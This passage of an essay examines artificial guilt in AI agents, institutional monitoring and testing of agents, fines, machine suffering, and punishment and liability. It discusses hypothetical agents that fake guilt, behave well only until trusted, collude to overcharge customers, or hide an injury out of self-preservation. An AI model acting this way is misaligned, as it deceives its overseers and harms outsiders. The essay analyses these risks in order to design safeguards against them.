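People may also be less selfish as owners than the simulated players were. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an experiment in which groups faced a shared risk. Cooperation and group success increased when participants let an artificial agent play on their behalf, though less so in groups that mixed humans and agents. Participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less. This is encouraging, but owners who share a risk with their group are also hurt if the group fails. They would have less reason to choose a generous agent if a selfish one harmed only strangers.

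### Somebody has to check that guilt is there

If owners can make their agents fake guilt, someone has to verify it, and verification is a form of monitoring. But checking an agent's disposition may take less work than checking every act, because an institution that has tested the agent's software doesn't need to check again until the software changes.

Whether this saves anything depends on how long a test remains valid. If monitoring costs 0.3 points per agent per round and guilt costs 0.21, as it does in the ten-round game, that leaves 0.09 points per round for verification. A test that costs 20 points per agent would then have to remain valid for at least 223 rounds. Monitoring would cost less for an agent that gets a new version of its software every 100 rounds.

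Testing is cheaper per robot in a large fleet because one test can cover 1,000 identical robots. The institution would still have to confirm that each robot was running the tested version and that learning from experience hadn't changed the robots' behavior. In a market of small traders who each use their own modified agent, every agent would need a separate test.

The test also needs funding. Owners of honest agents benefit when somebody exposes the dishonest ones, so each owner would prefer the others to pay. This is second-order free-riding again, which Sigmund and colleagues' solution would address by treating anyone who doesn't contribute to the institution as a defector. A marketplace could admit only agents whose owners had paid a testing fee.

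The testers would also need checking, and Sigmund and colleagues left open the question of "who guards the guardians". A tester who takes bribes could certify agents without guilt, and other agents would then cooperate with them. Such fraud might do more damage than a single missed violation, because partners that trust a certificate may stop checking for themselves.

### Fines that drive out guilt

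Adding fines to guilt doesn't always increase compliance. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. Lateness at those six rose to about twice its previous level and stayed high after they dropped the fine.

A common interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Economists call this crowding out. The experiment didn't measure guilt, so other explanations are possible. For example, the parents may have concluded that a small fine was the worst that would happen to them.

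An example with invented numbers shows how a fine can backfire. A parent gains 5 points by being late and loses 6 to guilt, so she comes on time. The centre then introduces a fine worth 2 points, and her guilt falls to 2. She now loses only 4 points by being late, so she comes late. When the centre drops the fine, her guilt stays at 2 and she has even less reason to come on time. A fine above 3 points would have worked, so the danger comes mainly from fines that reduce guilt but are too small to make up for the reduction.

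Artificial agents needn't have this weakness. A designer can write guilt and fines as separate terms, so that a fine of 2 leaves guilt at 6 and raises the total penalty to 8. An agent that learned from human text is harder to predict, since it might have learned the human pattern. A designer could test for this by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without a fine, and then removing the fine, as the day-care centres did.

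Fines could still crowd out guilt through the agents' owners. If an agent pays a fine and makes amends as well, its owner may decide that the fine is enough and disable the guilt to save money. If the fine is small, the agent could then break the norm more often, as parents in Haifa did when daycare centres began fining them for late pickup.

Something similar can happen in an evolving population. In Pereira and colleagues' model, unconditional cooperators earn only 0.01 points per round more than repentant defectors when guilt deducts 1.1 points. If an institution also fined each defection 1.1 points, repentant defectors would lose 2.2 points for their opening defection. The cooperators' lead would grow to 0.12 points per round, and they would replace the repentant defectors much faster.

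An institution that punishes every small wrong can produce a population of unconditional cooperators. Its fines keep defectors out while it exists, but if it later runs out of money, the cooperators have no defence against defectors. The institution can therefore make the population more dependent on punishment.

### Wrongs that partners commit together

The guilt models have two players, and the victim is always the partner, so they can't represent two agents that treat each other well while harming somebody else. If two sellers' pricing agents agree to overcharge customers, each keeps its promise to the other, so in the models' terms both are cooperating and neither agent's guilt counter rises.

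Social guilt can also fail in such cases, because an agent feels guilty only when its partner does. If the members of a group all wait for each other to feel guilty first, the group can wrong an outsider without any of them reacting.

People also feel guiltier about harming members of their own group than about harming others, according to research cited in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*. A team of agents given an accurate copy of human guilt could therefore become more loyal to one another without becoming any safer for the public.

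One reply is to design guilt that covers everybody. An agent could have social guilt towards rivals, so that they can't exploit it, and non-social guilt towards bystanders, who aren't playing against it. This would work if the designer fixed the agent's strategy. In an evolving population, the guilt towards bystanders would probably disappear, because an agent that compensates a bystander gets no future cooperation in return. A partner that ignored the bystander would earn more, and others would copy it.

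Outsiders therefore need protection that doesn't depend on the group's own reactions. An institution can take complaints from customers even if every seller's agent is satisfied. It can also make it worthwhile for agents to compensate outsiders by charging more to those that refuse.

### Dividing the work

If guilt works best for small wrongs between agents that meet repeatedly, an institution could leave those wrongs to the agents and deal with the rest. *Human Pro-Social Motivation and the Maintenance of Social Order* describes a similar division among people. It treats internalised norms, sustained by emotions such as guilt and shame, as the first of three pillars of social order, and other people's behaviour as the second.

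A mixed design for artificial agents could work as follows:

1. An agent that detects its own wrong tells the victim and makes amends within limits that its designer has set.
2. If the victim gets no amends, or the two disagree about what happened, the victim complains to the institution.
3. The institution examines the records and penalises an agent that refused to make amends it owed.
4. The institution also checks some interactions at random, to find wrongs against victims who don't know about them.

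In another invented example, a market has 1,000 interactions a day, and agents break a rule in 20 of them. Checking one interaction costs 0.1 points, so checking them all costs 100 points a day. In the mixed design, guilt settles 18 of the 20 wrongs. The institution investigates the other two at 5 points each and checks 50 interactions at random for another 5 points, so it spends 15 points a day instead of 100.

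If guilt led to no settlements and every victim complained, the institution would spend 100 points on investigations and 5 on random checks, so the mixed design would use more points than checking everything. The savings come from guilt as well as from waiting for complaints. Checking everything also has an advantage that the example leaves out, since agents might break the rule less often if they knew the institution would always notice.

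The institution should penalize an agent for refusing to make amends, not for the original wrong. An agent that owns up then loses only what it gives in amends, so it has no additional reason to hide what it did. It has to lose more by refusing. If amends take 1.1 points from the agent and the penalty for refusing takes 5, an agent that lacks guilt or fakes it will still make amends as long as the institution catches more than 22% of refusals. Maintaining this threat takes few resources if most agents never refuse.

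Agents could accept the penalty before they start to interact. In models that Han describes, asking partners for such a commitment produced more cooperation than punishing defectors without a prior agreement. Han also describes a model of companies racing to develop AI, in which penalising all unsafe behaviour discouraged some risk-taking that would have benefited society. Penalising it only where companies had voluntarily committed to safety reduced harmful risk-taking without this side effect. The companies in that model don't have guilt, so the result supports only the institutional half of the design.

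An institution could also vary how closely it watches each agent. Han describes strategies that check a partner in every round until the two have cooperated for long enough, and then check only occasionally. These strategies outperformed tit-for-tat when checking was sufficiently costly. An institution could do the same with new agents, and return to frequent checks whenever an agent refused to make amends or had its software changed. Without the later checks, a patient owner could have an agent behave well only until it gained trust.

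The hardest choice is deciding which wrongs are serious enough for the institution to handle. If it takes over too early, it spends resources on disputes that the agents could have settled and may crowd out their guilt. If it takes over too late, agents can keep doing harm as long as they make amends. A delivery robot that has blocked a corridor for ten minutes can give back the time, but if it has injured a patient, the hospital has to investigate whether or not the robot reports itself, because the robot can't undo the injury.

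## Would such a machine feel guilt, and should it?

Suppose the delivery robot that injured a patient raises its guilt counter, reports itself and apologises. The hospital can check all of this, but the patient may want to know whether the robot is really sorry. The answer affects whether anyone could punish the robot and whether building it was right.

### Is a guilt counter guilt?

Functionalist philosophers define a mental state by its usual causes and effects. On their view, guilt is whatever state arises from one's own wrongdoing, makes one worse off and leads to amends, whether it occurs in a brain or a circuit. Others hold that guilt must also hurt and involve accepting blame, and that a state with the same causes and effects but without these features would only imitate guilt.

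Even a functionalist can deny that the counter in Pereira and colleagues' model is guilt, because human guilt does much more. It can take over a person's attention, keep her awake and change how she sees herself. The counter only triggers a change of strategy and a loss of points, which the agent doesn't consider when it chooses a move.

The logical models come closer to acceptance of blame. An agent that holds itself responsible for something its own ideals forbid has at least some of the beliefs of a person who accepts blame, but the definitions don't require those beliefs to be painful. In *Could a robot feel pain?*, Sharkey (2024) distinguishes pain from nociception, a reflex response to an unpleasant stimulus. A robot that pulls its arm away from a hot plate could have something like nociception without feeling anything. Similarly, a robot could detect that it had done wrong and make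 amends without feeling guilty.

Sharkey also points out that we have to infer pain in others. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2020 that behaviour is enough for such inferences, so if a robot consistently behaves like a being with moral status, we should give it the same status. But behaviour is weaker evidence of feeling in a language model than in an animal such as a dog, because the model has learned from countless descriptions of guilt and could be reproducing them. The internal evidence is ambiguous too, since the "guilty" pattern inside Claude also responds to other people's guilt.

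Coeckelbergh (2010), in *Moral appearances*, argues that robots may not need real feelings to take part in moral life. He accepts that current robots have no feelings, and doubts we could ever establish whether a robot had them. But he thinks a robot that merely followed rules would be dangerous, like a psychopath. He suggests building robots that learn to appear emotional and fully moral, and defends this by arguing that human morality depends on appearances too.

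People manage without proof of each other's remorse, but they rarely rely on one apology and also watch whether the person does the same thing again. Because guilt can be faked, an agent's appearance of guilt helps its partner only if it predicts what the agent will do.

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose a way to build machines that might really feel something. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they object that researchers often treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent should have its own overriding goal of self-preservation. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, which keeps the body's internal state within the limits needed for survival. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, such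 a robot would have to sense danger to its own existence.

Losing power would be bad for such a robot itself, not just for its owner, so giving up charging time to a robot it had delayed would be something like a real sacrifice. But to feel guilty, it would also have to care about the patient. Self-preservation alone would make it fear punishment, which is the motive that guilt was supposed to replace, and would give it a reason to hide the patient's injury if the hospital might scrap it.

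### Guilt about the wrong things

A machine with real feelings could feel guilty when it had done nothing wrong. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), distinguishes feeling guilty from having good reason to. He proposes, roughly, that an act is wrong if it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry with him. In his view, calling the guilt warranted means accepting norms about when people should feel it.

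A guilt counter applies norms to an agent's actions but not to its feelings. If a hospital robot blocks a corridor to shield a fallen patient, its counter rises because it has broken the rule about keeping the corridor clear. On Gibbard's account, the robot did nothing wrong because there was no reason to feel guilty. To reach that conclusion itself, the robot would have to judge whether guilt made sense in the circumstances as well as whether it had broken the rule.

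Gibbard's distinction also helps with survivor guilt, which was a counterexample to the logical definitions. The survivor does feel guilty, but his guilt is unwarranted because he did nothing wrong.

However, combining Gibbard's proposal with the logical definitions can be circular. If an act is wrong when guilt about it is warranted, guilt can't simply be the belief that one has done wrong. Gibbard therefore identifies guilt partly by its social role, which is to respond to others' anger and help calm it. A programmer who followed him would define guilt by its causes and effects and write separate norms for when it is warranted.

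The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's essay *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) illustrates what happens when those norms are bad. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery but starts to feel guilty, because he has grown up believing that Jim belongs to Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. He feels even worse when Jim talks about freeing his children, who belong to a man Huck doesn't know. Huck sets off to turn Jim in, but when two men looking for runaways question him, he lies to protect Jim, and then feels guilty about that too.

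In Bennett's reading, Huck's sympathy for Jim overcomes a bad morality that Huck never questions. Bennett contrasts him with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who had some sympathy for his victims but suppressed it to follow terrible principles. Bennett thinks people should use their sympathies to test their principles, though he doesn't conclude that they should always act on sympathy.

Strengthening an agent's guilt makes it more obedient to whatever norms it has. An artificial Huck Finn with a guilt penalty but no sympathy would have turned Jim in. Staller and Petta's agents also obeyed the "finders keepers" norm when their concern for it was strong enough, and the same mechanism would enforce a rule that treated people as property.

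Huck also realises that he would have felt just as bad if he had turned Jim in, and decides to stop worrying about right and wrong. His reasoning is sound, because if an agent expects to lose 6 points to guilt whatever it does, the loss can't affect its choice.

A designer could let the agent judge whether its guilt was warranted, but it might then excuse itself too easily, like Turrini and colleagues' agents with high self-esteem. The ability that would let an artificial Huck reject the rules of slavery might also let a pricing agent reject a rule against cheating. As a compromise, the agent could stop and report any norm that seemed wrong, and leave the decision to people. This would prevent many self-serving excuses, but people can be wrong too, and most people in Huck's town would have told the agent to turn Jim in.

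### Should anyone build a machine that suffers?

If guilt really hurt a machine, whoever built it would have created something that could suffer. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. His argument has three main steps:

1. Nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons.
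2. Conscious machines could increase it enormously and irreversibly, since they might one day outnumber people.
3. Nobody can calculate this risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness, or of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals.

He wants research on the risk to continue in the meantime, and would end the ban early or extend it depending on the results.

Metzinger also lists four conditions that any system must meet in order to suffer. He doesn't claim that they are sufficient, but if a designer can block any one of them, the system can't suffer. Guilt would meet them as follows:

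| Condition for suffering | Simple guilt counter | Guilt as people feel it |
|---|---|---|
| The system is conscious | No evidence of this | Yes |
| It has a conscious model of itself, so it experiences states as its own | It records its own wrongs, but there is no evidence that it experiences them | Yes, because guilt is about what "I" did |
| Some of its experiences are bad for it, and it wants them to end | It loses points, but there is no evidence that the loss feels bad | Yes |
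| It experiences those states as real and can't distance itself from them | No evidence of this | Usually |

A guilty person must see the wrong as her own and feel bad about it, so a designer who wanted a machine to feel guilt would be deliberately trying to meet the second and third conditions. Metzinger would stop before that, because he thinks we should treat any system with a conscious self-model, however basic, as an object of moral concern.

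Metzinger also expects suffering to become commercially attractive if it helps machines learn faster. The most useful kind would motivate a system from within, affect many kinds of task and be impossible for the system to remove. An institution that relied on guilt would want guilt to have similar properties, since agents could otherwise drop it or fake it. Making guilt more reliable could therefore make it more like the suffering he warns about.

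Krzanowski (2024), in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, replies that Metzinger's argument is based on a category error, like calling the number two blue. According to Krzanowski, Metzinger assumes that conscious machines would have all the mental capacities of conscious animals, including the capacity to suffer, and then treats this assumption about imaginary machines as a fact about machines that people might build. Krzanowski doesn't object to such speculation in philosophy, only to a ban based on it. He agrees with Metzinger's proposal as a general warning against uncontrolled AI development.

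This reply overstates Metzinger's claim. Metzinger allows for conscious machines that never suffer, and for machines that suffer in ways people can't imagine. His argument needs only the possibility of suffering. A better objection is that possibility alone doesn't justify a ban on research, because people also need some idea of how likely suffering is. A critic could ask researchers to find out how likely it is instead of stopping, as Metzinger wants. Metzinger admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be what first creates it.

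Another response is to design machines that can't suffer. Metzinger discusses a proposal by Agarwal and Edelman (2020) for a system that models itself and avoids bad states, but is aware that the model and the states are only representations. It could represent that it had injured a patient, and give this high priority, without experiencing the guilt as its own pain. This awareness would take more computing power and might make the system less efficient. Some philosophers would deny that the system could accept blame if it didn't identify with the wrongdoer. If they are right, it would have only functional guilt, but this may be all an institution needs.

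None of the simulations described so far required an agent to feel anything. Where guilt improved cooperation, it was represented as a number or a rule. As far as this evidence goes, real feelings would add a risk of suffering without any known benefit to those who rely on the agent.

However, choosing functional guilt avoids this risk only if guilt can function without being felt. If functionalists are right, a machine whose guilt did everything that human guilt does would feel guilty. A designer who takes this possibility seriously has a reason to keep the mechanism simple. It could record the wrong, prompt limited amends and then reset, without reproducing the less useful parts of human guilt, such as the intrusive thoughts that Metzinger mentions in people with severe insomnia.

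### Can a machine deserve punishment?

Some philosophers think a machine could deserve punishment only if it could suffer. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considers an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. He argues that the programmers can't fairly be held responsible, because they designed the weapon to make its own choices, and that the commander can't be either, because the weapon chose the target. Nobody can punish the weapon, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because in a just war somebody must be responsible for the killing.

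One objection to autonomous weapons is that nobody could appropriately be punished for what they do. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. It would be perverse to try to answer it by building a weapon that felt guilt, because engineers would be giving a machine the capacity to suffer so that there was somebody to punish.

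Sparrow may also excuse people too easily. A programmer who can't predict what a weapon will do can still be held responsible for releasing it, as can a commander for sending it into an area full of civilians. Arkin's armed robot makes one such decision explicit by requiring an operator who overrides its guilt restrictions to accept responsibility for the override.

In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), Danaher argues that people will want to punish somebody for harm done by robots even when nobody deserves it. He worries that they will blame scapegoats or lose trust in the law. But he also sees an opportunity for people who want justice to depend less on retribution.

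There is now evidence that people want to punish machines. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments with more than 6,000 participants. People gave up their own money to punish unfair algorithms about as often as they did to punish unfair humans. It is less clear how satisfying they found it. The underlying paper, Eng and Yam's *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, reports that people in one study felt less sense of justice after punishing a machine than after punishing a person. Two further studies replicated only some of the findings.

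Dolan explains that people could also feel more strongly that justice had been done if the machine sounded hurt or promised to make fairer offers. Eng and Yam tested two possible reasons for wanting to punish, communication and retribution. If people want to communicate that the machine did wrong, functional guilt could be a suitable response, since the machine would register the wrong and change. If they want retribution, only a machine that suffered would give them that, although one that pretended to suffer might also satisfy them.

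Some people may give up money to punish a machine because they want to improve it. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, participants decided whether to accept another player's division of a sum of money. They were less willing to accept unfair offers when they knew their choices would train an AI, even one they would never encounter. So a person can have a good reason to penalise an algorithm that doesn't deserve punishment.

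### Would guilty machines protect their makers?

People don't always react as strongly to machines as to humans. *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which people felt less outrage when an AI denied loans to minority applicants than when a human did. They became even more forgiving after learning how the algorithm had picked up its bias from historical data. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the punishment experiments, since people may react differently to discrimination against others than to an unfair offer made to them.

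A machine that showed guilt could give its maker similar protection. Its apology would draw attention to the machine and might satisfy a victim who would otherwise ask why the maker sold it. The maker could also write the apology without fixing the fault.

If apologies lead victims to claim less, makers could have less reason to keep their robots safe. Suppose a hospital robot has a 30% chance of injuring somebody because of a faulty sensor. An injury would lead to a claim for $100,000, and fixing the sensor costs $20,000. If the maker has to pay the full claim, its expected loss is $30,000, so it saves money by fixing the sensor. If a moving apology leads victims to claim only half as much, the expected loss falls to $15,000, and the maker saves money by not fixing it.

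The law could make this worse by treating the robot as the responsible party. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, examines arguments for giving AI systems their own legal status, often by comparison with corporations. He concludes that most legal systems could do this, but that the arguments don't establish that they should. A robot with legal status but no money couldn't compensate an injured patient. If the law also shielded its maker from liability, the patient could get an apology from the robot but no compensation from either.

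A designer can prevent this by keeping the robot's amends separate from its maker's liability. The robot can apologise, call a nurse and save its records, while the maker still owes whatever it would have owed if the robot had said nothing. The robot also shouldn't claim sole responsibility before anyone has investigated, because it may not know that its sensor was faulty.

Guilt records could also help investigators find faults that a maker would prefer to hide. If one robot in a fleet of 1,000 reports hitting a bed, the cause may be damage to that robot or bad luck. But if 200 identical robots report the same accident at the same kind of corner, the cause is much more likely to be the design, and the maker has to explain why it sold the robots.
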